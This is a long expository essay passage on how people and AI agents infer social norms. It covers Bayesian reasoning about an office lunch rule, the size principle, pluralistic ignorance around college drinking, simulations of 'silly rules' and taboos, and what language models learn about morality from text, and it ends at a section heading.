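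Let R be the hypothesis that an office has a rule of eating lunch at noon, and let D be what a new employee has observed. Bayes' rule is:

P(R given D) = P(D given R) × P(R) ÷ [P(D given R) × P(R) + P(D given no R) × P(no R)]

- **P(R)**, the prior, is how probable the rule seemed before the employee watched anyone. P(no R) is 1 minus this number.
- **P(D given R)** is how probable the observed behavior would be if the office had the rule.
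- **P(D given no R)** is how probable the same behavior would be if it had no such rule.
- **P(R given D)**, the posterior, is how probable the rule should seem after the observation.

Suppose the prior probability of a rule that employees eat lunch at noon is 10 percent. If there is a rule, each colleague has a 95 percent chance of eating at noon, and if there is none, a 50 percent chance. After the employee sees one colleague go to lunch at noon, the posterior probability of a rule is 0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 17 percent. One action makes the rule somewhat more likely, but there is still probably no rule.

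If five colleagues decide independently when to eat, the probability that all five go at noon is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, with a rule and 0.5⁵, or 0.03, without one. Seeing all five go at noon raises the probability the employee assigns to a rule to about 73 percent.

Now suppose the cafeteria opens at noon and most people like their food hot, so 90 percent would eat at noon anyway. Five noon lunches are quite likely even without a rule, and the posterior probability of a rule is only about 13 percent. The employee has seen the same behavior in both cases. The conclusion depends on what people would have done without a rule, which the employee cannot learn by watching them eat at noon.

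A single rebuke can make up for this. A sixth colleague eats at eleven, and somebody scolds him for it. If that whole episode is 30 times more likely with a rule than without one, the probability of a rule rises from 13 to about 81 percent.

| What the employee has seen | Share who would eat at noon without a rule | Probability of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| One colleague eats at noon | 50% | 17% |
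| Five colleagues eat at noon | 50% | 73% |
| Five colleagues eat at noon | 90% | 13% |
| The same five, then a rebuke for eating at eleven | 90% | 81% |

Even a probability of 99 percent would not show that the rule was a good one.

### Telling a rule from a shared preference

The most useful evidence of a rule is behavior that the rule would make likely and people's own wishes would make unlikely. For example, a colleague who starts work at six and is hungry by eleven might wait until noon to eat only 20 percent of the time if she were free to choose. Her noon lunch would then be almost five times as likely with a rule as without one. Seeing two such colleagues eat at noon would raise the probability of a rule from 10 to about 71 percent, nearly as much as seeing five colleagues with no strong preference do so.

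Shared behavior is stronger evidence of a rule when people want different things. If early risers, late risers and people on diets all eat at noon, their appetites are a poor explanation. But if they all eat at the same cafeteria and all like it, their shared preference could easily explain the choice without a rule.

Sanctions are informative because they show what people expect of one another, which is part of Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. But the employee can misread a rebuke, since the colleague who scolded the early eater may just have wanted company. If the episode is only three times as likely when there is a rule as when there isn't, the probability of a rule rises from 13 to about 30 percent, not 81.

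When people break a pattern, their apologies and excuses can be evidence that the pattern is a rule. Someone who leaves for lunch at eleven and mentions a dentist's appointment is treating the early lunch as something to explain, and people seldom make excuses for breaking a mere habit. Hiding can be evidence too, as with the Ik who mended their roofs at night.

Seeing one person eat lunch at noon five times is weaker evidence of a rule than seeing five people do it once each. Suppose that, without a rule, half the staff eat at noon every day and the other half never do. An employee who watches one randomly chosen colleague for a week then has a 50 percent chance of seeing five noon lunches, compared with 3 percent if she watches a different colleague each day. If a colleague who follows the rule also does so every day, the week's observations leave the probability of a rule at 17 percent,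 the same as after a single lunch. Repeated observations of one person help rule out an accident, but they can't distinguish a rule from a personal habit.

Similarly, five friends who always eat together may provide little more evidence than one person, because one of them may choose the time for all five. So the three-year-olds in the Australian toy experiment had some reason to prefer a method that several adults had each used once over one that a single adult had used repeatedly.

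### When acting on a small probability makes sense

The new employee has to choose when to eat while still unsure whether there is a rule. Suppose breaking a real rule would be nine times as bad as obeying an imaginary one, because breaking it would annoy the whole office, while waiting until noon is only a slight nuisance. If the probability of a rule is *p*, the expected harm is 9 × *p* from ignoring it and 1 × (1 − *p*) from obeying it. Obeying is better whenever *p* is above 10 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

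After seeing one colleague eat at noon, the employee should therefore also wait until noon, although there is an 83 percent chance that no rule exists. The employee is being careful and does not believe there is a rule, so this is not a false norm inference. It would become one if the employee forgot the reason for being careful and started telling newcomers that everyone had to eat at noon.

A child who objects after seeing one action may be reasoning similarly. One child might start out thinking there is a 40 percent chance of a rule, and object only if a rule is more likely than not. If the action is 1.9 times likelier with a rule, as in the office, the probability rises to 56 percent and the child objects. Another child might start at 10 percent, reach 17 percent, and object anyway because correcting a puppet seems harmless. Researchers cannot tell from protests alone whether a child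 has a high prior or a low threshold for objecting. Asking the children how sure they are might help, because only the first thinks there probably is a rule.

Children may well have a low threshold for correcting a puppet. Max could not retaliate, and the experimenters had encouraged the children to correct him during the warm-up. Their threshold for following a rule may be different, since children have to give something up to follow an imaginary rule but mainly inconvenience somebody else by enforcing it.

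The consequences of mistakes also matter for an evolutionary argument that *Rethinking Norm Psychology* criticizes. According to this argument, natural selection favored inferring too many rules because missing a real one was dangerous. That danger is a reason to act as if there were a rule, but it does not make the rule more probable. A cautious person could avoid the danger without holding any false beliefs.

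The odd actions in the junk experiment were weak evidence in themselves that a rule existed. An adult with no rule to follow would be unlikely to push things around with a piece of trash, but an adult following a rule would be unlikely to do so too, because the rule could have required any number of other odd actions. Suppose an adult with no rule to follow is equally likely to do any of 100 things with the junk, and that a rule is equally likely to require any of the 100. If the prior probability of a rule is 10 percent, it is still 10 percent after a child sees one of these actions. If a second stranger independently does the same thing, the probability of a rule requiring it rises to about 92 percent. On these assumptions, a child gets almost no evidence from one arbitrary action that a rule exists, but a child who already expects a rule can still learn from it what to protest about.

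### The size principle

The employee in these examples had a particular rule in mind, but learners often also have to work out how far a rule extends, such as whether it covers visitors or only staff. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several co-authors have argued that people do this with a form of statistical reasoning called the size principle. When two possible rules fit the examples and one is contained in the other, the narrower rule is more likely, and each further example that fits both strengthens the case for it.

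May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend has dice with six to 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a 10-sided die would probably have landed on a higher number at least once. This sequence of rolls is about 460 times more likely with a six-sided die than with a 10-sided one. If the friend has one die of each kind, the probability that they rolled the six-sided die is about 83 percent.

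Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), applied this to the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose there are 20 ways of causing a bad outcome and 20 ways of failing to prevent it. A rule against causing the outcome has 20 possible violations, and a rule that also covers failing to prevent it has 40. If someone picks examples of violations at random, each case of causing the outcome has a 1 in 20 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 40 chance under the broad one. One such example therefore favors the narrow rule by 2 to 1, three by 8 to 1 and five by 32 to 1. From such examples alone, a learner can infer that failing to prevent the outcome is allowed without being told so.

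According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the article, the experiments followed this pattern. When every example of a violation was an action that caused an outcome, participants counted similar actions as violations, but not failures to prevent the outcome. They counted such failures only when the examples included some.

However, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example was enough to make participants favor the narrow rule. Under the size principle, a single example supports the narrow rule only weakly, so participants probably expected a narrow rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols suggest that participants had formed an overhypothesis, a general expectation about what rules are like, from the many rules they already knew.

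To test this, they taught participants three invented rules. Participants who learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule the same way than those who learned rules against producing one. Learning three such rules also had more effect than learning one. The experiments show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule, but they don't show that experience created the original expectation.

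An overhypothesis could also affect whether a child expects a rule at all. A three-year-old whom adults often correct for holding a spoon or a pencil the wrong way has some reason to think there is a right way to hold unfamiliar objects too. But experience could also teach people not to expect a rule. In Nichols's account, as May describes it, people come to assume that an action is permissible unless a rule forbids it. They may learn this from how others teach them, since a teacher who lists what is forbidden suggests that everything else is allowed.

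### Does a rule for Glerks apply to Hibbles?

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) used the size principle to study which people a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, some Hibbles and the rest Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were pointed out, each with the words "This is against the rule." They had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

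The researchers varied the size of the group from which the four examples came. If the group made up 20 percent of the population and the rule applied to everyone, it would be unlikely for all four violations to come from that group by chance. The size principle therefore favors a rule for that group over a rule for everyone by (1 ÷ 0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group made up 80 percent, the coincidence would be much less surprising, and the ratio would be only 2.4 to 1.

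The table compares the share of participants who applied the rule to the other group with the share predicted by a model in which both rules were equally likely beforehand. In the 100 percent condition, the other group did not live on the island. The researchers tested the 120 children, aged five to eight, in only two of the conditions.

| Size of the group with the violations | Model's prediction | Adults | Children |
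|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | – |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but the adults applied the rule to the other group far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias toward rules that cover everyone.

A bias of this kind cannot fully explain the figures, because the model would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of the broader rule to get 28 percent in the 20 percent condition, but only about 2 to 1 to get 48 percent in the 80 percent condition. Adults therefore seem to have given the group's size much less weight than the formula does. Perhaps they didn't think of the four examples as a random sample. If the person making the video chose to point at Glerks, the absence of Hibbles would not be evidence about the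 rule. The percentages are also shares of people's answers, which need not match how sure each person was.

Younger children accounted for most of the insensitivity to group size. In the 20 percent condition, five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group in 66 percent of their answers, compared with 38 percent for seven- and eight-year-olds. Sensitivity to group size seems to increase with age, but not every test showed this clearly. The two age groups differed significantly when the researchers scored each child's answers about a rule together (p = .01). When they analyzed the answers separately, the effect of age was barely significant for a newcomer to the island (p = .046) and not significant for members of the other group (p = .075).

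The younger children who readily applied a rule to everyone had seen individuals break an explicit rule, while children in the earlier Hibble studies, who tied behavior to a group, had heard generic descriptions of what each group did. This difference in evidence may explain why the results seem to conflict. In a 2021 meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir had already argued that researchers should compare children's judgments with what the evidence supports, not with random guessing. A child who has heard only about Hibbles has better evidence for a rule about Hibbles than for a rule about everyone. Across 40 effects from studies with 1,369 children, Partington and colleagues found no general bias toward narrow rules.

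In this work, the learner already knows there is a rule. The island's visitors were told that four inhabitants had broken one, so they only had to work out who it applied to. A child watching a stranger with a snail shell has not been told that a rule exists. A learner can use statistics well to infer a rule's scope and still tend to see rules everywhere.

It can also be rational to infer a rule that is morally wrong. May points out that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society count as a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. *Learning social rules* similarly objects that someone can correctly learn that only men may vote without asking what purpose voting rights serve or why that purpose would exclude women.

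### Norms as shared constraints

Another group of models covers evidence from how people behave and how others react. These models treat a norm as a constraint that everyone in a situation shares, and desires as particular to each person. One diner who carries a tray across a cafeteria may like tidying up, but if diners with different habits all do it, a shared norm becomes the better explanation.

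Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason this way. They described two scenes to 200 adults in the United States. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches.

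For each scene, some participants estimated how likely the norm was at the start, what each character wanted, and how likely the characters were to take certain actions with and without the norm. Tan and Ong used these estimates in Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the norm should seem after each action, then compared the results with other participants' judgments.

People's belief in the norm fell after Bailey left the tray and rose again if Casey objected. The same happened with Avery and Darcy. Likewise, in the worked example, the sixth colleague's early lunch alone would lower the probability of a noon rule from 13 to about 7 percent, but the rebuke raises it to 81 percent.

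Tan and Ong's models differed in whether norms affect what people want, what they do, or both. Their predictions correlated closely with participants' average judgments (.83 to .98). But the correlations cover only a few kinds of questions, so even a rough model could score well. In the tray scene, a model without norms scored .944, the same as the version Tan and Ong prefer, in which norms affect both desires and actions. But in the litter scene, the model without norms scored .772 and the preferred version scored .934.

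The experiment is better evidence of how people lose confidence in a norm than of how they discover one. Many participants were already sure that people should return trays and not litter, so seeing someone comply could hardly make them more sure. The researchers had also put each norm into words for them. Tan and Ong suggest that future experiments use an unfamiliar setting, where participants don't know the norms.

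Oldenburg and Tan later built software agents that face something closer to this problem, described in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). They placed four agents in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules. One rule prohibited taking apples from another agent's land, and another required the agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent dirty. The fourth agent, a newcomer, could see everything the others did but was not told the rules and saw no punishments.

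The newcomer's program contained 68 possible rules, each with a prior probability of 5 percent. After every move by another agent, it calculated how likely that move would be if the agent were pursuing its own reward under a given rule. An agent that walked around a ripe apple on a neighbor's land gave up a reward, which made a rule against taking the apple more likely. The newcomer followed a rule once the rule's probability reached 95 percent.

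It learned quickly, but it also adopted many rules that nobody was following. After 300 steps, it had adopted 83 percent of the real rules on average, while methods that learn by trial and error can need millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the rules it had adopted were real, down from 47 percent a quarter of the way through, so more observation did not solve the problem. These averages imply that it had adopted roughly 13 rules by the end, about nine of them false.

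These errors came from the way the program weighed the evidence. A high prior or a low threshold cannot explain them, since the prior was 5 percent and the threshold was 95 percent. The cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, so the agents rarely or never had a chance to move around while it was very dirty. The newcomer sometimes inferred a rule against moving when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, mistaking a side effect of the cleaning for a prohibition.

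The program also evaluated each possible rule separately, because comparing every combination of 68 rules would have taken too much computation. Cleaning a river that is 45 percent dirty fits both a rule to clean at 30 percent and a rule to clean at 40 percent, so the program counted it as evidence for both. A full Bayesian calculation would account for the fact that either rule alone is enough to explain the cleaning.

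The newcomer missed a real rule for a different reason. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed to catch up. The newcomer treated these failures as evidence that there was no obligation, so after 300 steps it gave the rule an average probability of only 40 percent. An apology from the farmer would have been useful evidence, but the agents could not apologize.

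Oldenburg and Tan made the task easier in several ways. The program assumed that the others shared one set of rules and knew them with certainty. It had a reasonably accurate model of the world and of the other agents, including what they would want to do without any rules. The new employee has to guess this. The program's list of possible rules included the right ones. Oldenburg and Tan also built in a penalty for breaking a rule, so the program complied without having to judge whether the rule was any good. People who watch strangers rarely know this much about them, and the same conduct can fit many combinations of wishes and rules.

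In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents to watch. The learners tried out possible rules, took one another's compliance as evidence, and eventually agreed on several rules that none of them had held at the start. One of the most common was a rule against moving while facing east.

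## What does it cost to see rules that are not there?

The simulated agents that agreed not to move while facing east probably lost little by it. People who see a rule where there is none can lose more, because they may give up things they want or help sustain a practice that most of the group would rather drop. Some researchers argue, however, that pointless rules can benefit a group if the rules actually exist.

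### Students who thought everyone else liked drinking

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a practice but believe the others approve of it. Drinking at American universities is a well-measured case. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, describe a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller in which students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. If they answered honestly, many of them must have been wrong about the others, since students can't on average be less comfortable than the average student.

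In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, almost two thirds of students said they held the moderate view that getting drunk occasionally is okay if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 percent chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

Prentice and Miller also found that male students' own attitudes moved over time toward what they wrongly believed the average student thought, although women's did not. Both men and women showed signs of alienation from the university when they believed their views were unusual.

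These students were wrong about what others approved of, which is the injunctive norm. Students also overestimate how much others drink. *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, reports that Perkins found this among more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges. A co-author attributed it to students judging by the few drinkers who are most visible.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether correcting the first mistake would change behavior. They randomly assigned 452 first-year students, soon after they arrived at Princeton, to one of two kinds of discussion. Some students learned that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and talked about why. The others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking less than the others.

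The university wanted every student to have a discussion, so the experiment can't show how either kind of discussion compares with none. Students also attended in only about 24 groups, with people they lived with, and may have influenced one another afterwards. Other results suggested that learning about the misperception had weakened the pressure to conform, perhaps because a norm loses force once people know some others have doubts about it.

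Just getting students to talk might not have worked. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* points out that people may tailor what they say to the consensus they expect, so a discussion can end in a plan to drink heavily that nobody wanted. The Princeton students avoided this problem by starting from survey results.

People misjudge one another on other subjects too, and not always in the same direction. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a 2025 study of 3,653 people in 11 countries, found that people in every country overestimated how many others were climate sceptics. In seven countries they underestimated how many thought climate change was mainly human-caused, by 12 percentage points in Brazil but only about one in Canada. In the other four they overestimated this number, by 17 points in China. These are beliefs about a fact, whereas support for a policy is closer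 to a norm. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that people in the United States underestimate support for climate policies by nearly half. The researchers think this may have held back legislation, but they call for experiments on its causes.

### How an imagined rule becomes real

Pluralistic ignorance can preserve a rule that few people want. People can also create a rule by mistaking a habit for one, as they might if everyone in the office eats at noon only because the cafeteria opens then.

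1. One day a colleague leaves for lunch at eleven, and somebody scolds him. The person who objects may believe that there is a rule, or may just dislike the surprise. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is this simple, because unexpected behavior tends to be unpleasant and people are less friendly when they feel bad.
2. The colleague eats at noon from then on, and so do two others who heard the rebuke. None of them thinks the hour matters, but waiting is easier than quarreling.
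3. A newcomer sees everyone eating at noon and hears about the rebuke. She reasonably concludes that there is a rule, and starts waiting until noon herself.
4. She warns the next newcomer. Eventually enough people eat at noon because they believe that others do so and expect it of them.

At that point the rule can be in force by Bicchieri's conditions, though not yet by Brennan's. The latest newcomers are then correct that there is a rule, although the person who first objected was not. The rule could later meet Brennan's conditions as well if people adopt the attitude they attribute to everyone else, as the male students did.

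The wording of the rebuke probably matters. *Punish and Voice* (2013) reports that punishment increased cooperation in a public goods game when it also signaled a norm. So saying "We eat at noon here" may do more to establish a rule than an angry look, whose meaning is less clear.

The process could stop at any step if people asked around, or if a colleague kept leaving at eleven and nobody objected again. But once everyone complies, nobody sees what would happen to someone who didn't. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a 2026 study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, notes that a misperceived norm can persist through public behavior and institutional practice even after private attitudes have changed.

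The research on drinking is evidence only about the later steps, because the students arrived at campuses where the norm already existed. It supports the claim that people can maintain a norm by misreading one another, but it doesn't show how often a norm begins with a mistake.

### Why a pointless rule might help

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, makes nobody else materially better off, though the group may take the rule very seriously.

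One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, which seems to serve no purpose, and use only dark ones. During one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Their mockery is better evidence of a rule than the fact that some steps seem useless. A learner who skipped those steps might make a good arrow and still offend the group.

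Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can help people find out whether their group enforces its important ones. In their simulation, a group has 100 members, each of whom punishes either every violation they witness or none. When two members meet, one is a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains a point when the outsider obeys an important rule and loses one when he breaks it, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's score.

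Staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the share, but they learn about it from each encounter and can leave for good if they think it is too low. Silly rules add encounters to those over important rules, so members learn more without putting a victim at risk. But punishers lose a little in every encounter by signaling that they will punish.

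| Share of punishers | What members believe at the start | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | They are fairly sure it is 60% | More groups shrink or collapse |
| 60% | They guess 60% but are very unsure | Groups keep more members, if signaling is cheap |
| 40% | They guess 60% but are very unsure | Groups break up sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the second case, when nine out of 10 encounters concerned silly rules, about 75 percent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. In the last case, it is better for the group to break up, because members lose on average by staying.

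Punishers come out ahead only if they lose very few points per signal. If 60 percent of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 points on average from an important encounter. Members are victims half the time, so each gains an average of 0.1 points per important encounter before subtracting the points lost to signaling. With nine silly encounters for every important one, a punisher signals 10 times for each 0.1-point gain. Those signals take away 0.2 points, twice the gain, at 0.02 points each, but only 0.005 points at 0.0005 each.

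The benefit also depends on whoever enforces the silly rules enforcing the important ones too, which may often not be the case. If the colleague who polices the lunch hour ignores theft from the refrigerator, people can learn little from her rebukes about whether their food is safe there.

Everyone in the simulation also knows exactly what the rules are. A member who imagined an extra rule would see people break it without punishment, conclude that the group was bad at enforcing its rules, and perhaps leave a group worth staying in. The argument therefore supports having some silly rules, but not imagining rules the group doesn't have.

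### The taboo on a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) looked for a different benefit, practice at enforcing rules. They simulated populations of 12 agents that learned by trial and error and at first didn't know how to find food. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries, which came in 24 colors and were worth four points each. One color was poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only one point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

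Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a color change that the other agents could see but it could not. An attacker gained 15 points for zapping a marked agent instead of losing 20. In a third set of populations, one particular harmless berry was also taboo.

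The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and the group then eventually earned more points, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. They learned faster when there was an additional, pointless taboo. This extra taboo significantly raised the group's total in the fourth, fifth and sixth of 10 training periods, although the result for the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for the 10 comparisons.

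The agents first stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries, because they had little reason to until others punished reliably. A second taboo produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (r = -.79). The correlation was weaker and not significant in the 15 populations with both taboos (r = -.39). But when the researchers put single agents in a room with a marked one, those trained with both taboos were quicker to zap it.

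An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that the second taboo kept reducing poisoning but increased the group's total points only in the middle of training. It suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless taboo later offset the health benefit, or that agents were avoiding poison partly by moving more slowly. A 2021 manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes these drawbacks as a strong counterweight to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

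In the 2020 version, the benefit also tended to be larger when more agents foraged together, when there were more kinds of berries and when the poison took longer to work, though none of these trends was steady. A silly rule therefore seems most useful where people often see one another's violations and can't easily discover the dangers for themselves.

### From simulated berries to people

No agent had to infer a rule in this simulation, because the researchers decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The payoffs also make imaginary rules worse for the group than silly ones. Punishing a marked agent reduces the group's total by 20 points, while punishing an unmarked one reduces it by 55.

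It is also unclear how much practice people need. The agents had to learn to recognize an offender, chase it and aim, whereas a three-year-old already knows how to tell a puppet it is doing something wrong. For people, the harder skill may be judging when to object and how harshly. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that people adjust how they punish after watching others. The study was also designed to test whether they apply what they learn to new kinds of violation. If they do, enforcing a dress code might help train people to enforce more important rules. No experiment described here has tested this in children, so there is little basis for saying that correcting Max over a snail shell prepares a child to object to theft.

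The berry experiment also did not test a second *useful* taboo, which might have provided the same practice and prevented more harm. The 2021 manuscript includes a reasonable answer: useful rules are hard to invent because someone has to know what causes the harm, while a group can make up a silly rule whenever it wants.

The agents lost little by obeying the harmless taboo because they could eat 22 other safe kinds of berry. Many real rules that seem pointless are far more burdensome. A norm of heavy drinking isn't silly in this sense, since it harms people. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that higher payoffs in a simulation don't show that silly rules evolved for this reason.

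### Newcomers that copy everything

A follow-up, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026), used language models and did require them to infer the rule. A newcomer joined two other agents that were discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden silly rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response."

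Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they used a leading model. They did better with an added component that analyzed the group's messages and edited theirs to match. The researchers then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied those too. In one case, the rule required a single symbol, but the component inferred that every response also needed a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

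Copying everything can be sensible when it takes little effort and the newcomer can't tell from a refusal what was missing. One version of the component had also been told simply to make the newcomer's messages consistent with the group's, so its copying is unsurprising. But versions that compared accepted messages with refused ones, or reasoned about what members expected, also copied quirks.

The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting responses to 200 words and introducing quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly all versions, by more than half with the model that had previously done best. A newcomer that could tell quirks from rules would have dropped the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, in which preschoolers copied useless actions less when copying had a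 downside.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned of a related problem in 2018. An AI system that treats every enforced rule as equally important will cut back on all of them when it can't follow them all, instead of dropping the silly ones first. The newcomers in the 2026 experiment wasted words on habits that were not rules.

*NormGym* (2026) reports a different failure, in which language-model agents in an unfamiliar community learned from their own violations but not from seeing others break or follow the rules. Training helped little. Such an agent would learn the office's lunch rule only if it was rebuked for leaving at eleven, even if it had already seen a colleague rebuked for the same thing.

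## What do language models learn about norms from text?

The language-model agents in the last two experiments were slow to learn the rules of an unfamiliar group, but they already knew a lot about the norms of ordinary life. The writing that models learn from is a poor record of how often people do things, but a better one of what they object to. Models trained on it can predict very accurately how Americans judge everyday behavior, but they know much less about how such judgments differ between countries.

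### Reports, rules, advice and fiction

*Organize the Web* introduced a scheme that sorts web pages into 24 formats. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses the same scheme and lists the formats, which include news articles, discussion forums, legal notices, how-to guides, personal blogs, reviews and creative writing.

Several of these formats might mention eating on a bus. A transit company's notice prohibits it, a passenger complains on a forum about a man with fried fish, a travel blogger advises visitors to finish their snacks before boarding, and a character in a novel shares an orange with a stranger. Only the complaint reports something that happened. The notice states a rule, the blogger may be passing on a rule or giving an opinion, and the scene in the novel is invented. A base model learns from all four, but none of them shows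 how many passengers eat on an ordinary day.

A model can learn that these pages differ without anyone labeling them. A sentence about food on a bus continues differently in a legal notice than in a novel, so the model predicts better if it learns the difference. But it can predict each kind of page well without working out what passengers usually do.

### When a rare act gets more mentions

People rarely write down what their readers already take for granted. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The result is reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news articles mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle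 crashes, although motorcycle crashes are probably more common.

The same can happen with conduct. Suppose passengers look at their phones on 6 million of 10 million bus rides and clip their fingernails on 1,000. Almost nobody writes about passengers looking at their phones.

| | Looking at a phone | Clipping fingernails |
|---|---|---|
| Rides on which it happens | 6,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that somebody writes about it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
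| Mentions in text | 60 | 100 |
| Mentions that are complaints | 3 | 90 |

A learner who judged how common a behavior is by counting mentions would conclude that more passengers clip their nails than look at their phones, although looking at phones is 6,000 times as common. The share of mentions that are complaints is more useful. It is 90 percent for nail-clipping and 5 percent for phone use, which correctly suggests that people mind nail-clipping more.

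Even so, the complaints may exaggerate how many people mind. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 witnesses dislike the nail-clipping and 600 don't care. If one in five of those who dislike it and one in 100 of the others write about it, there will be 80 complaints and six neutral remarks. About 93 percent of the mentions are negative, although only 40 percent of the witnesses disliked it. For norms that everyone obeys, complaints understate how many people would mind a violation, because people rarely write about violations that don't happen.

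Models can partly correct for reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested whether models knew the typical colors of objects, which people seldom mention. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated the bias in their training text, but the larger models in this study came much closer to human judgments. Text contains clues to how common an act is besides how often people mention it. For example, a passenger who writes "I couldn't believe it, he was clipping his nails" implies that the act is rare.

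People who depend on others' descriptions face a similar problem. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about animal colors fit the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

### A moral direction in an early model

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found early evidence that a model can learn from text which actions people condemn. They studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words and, unlike the later system Delphi, was not trained on moral judgments.

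BERT turns a sentence into hundreds of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. Schramowski and colleagues entered questions such as "Should I lie?", using good, bad and neutral verbs, then calculated the direction in which the points varied most. Good actions tended toward one end and bad actions toward the other, so a new phrase's position along this direction could serve as its moral score.

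The scores correlated strongly with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students (r = .78) and 234 online participants (r = .79). They also reflected some context, since "killing people" scored -1.0 and "killing time" 0.4. But although about 90 percent of the online participants approved of eating meat, it scored -0.6, the same as "stealing". The method also depended on which verbs the researchers started from, and with random ones the correlation was moderate at best.

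In another test, BERT filled the gap in sentences such as "Greeting my friend is a ___ behaviour." For most good or neutral actions, its first choice was "common", which the researchers discarded as too general. Schramowski and colleagues warned against using such models for moral advice, because the scores reflect the views of whoever wrote the text rather than what is right.

Language models seem to learn some moral distinctions before post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, looking for internal directions corresponding to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In every base model, these directions helped to pick out Reddit posts that people had labeled with each concern. The separation was sometimes slight, even at the stage of the model's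 processing where it was strongest.

These distinctions existed before post-training, which then changed them. For example, it made the concern for care more distinct in one Llama model and all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

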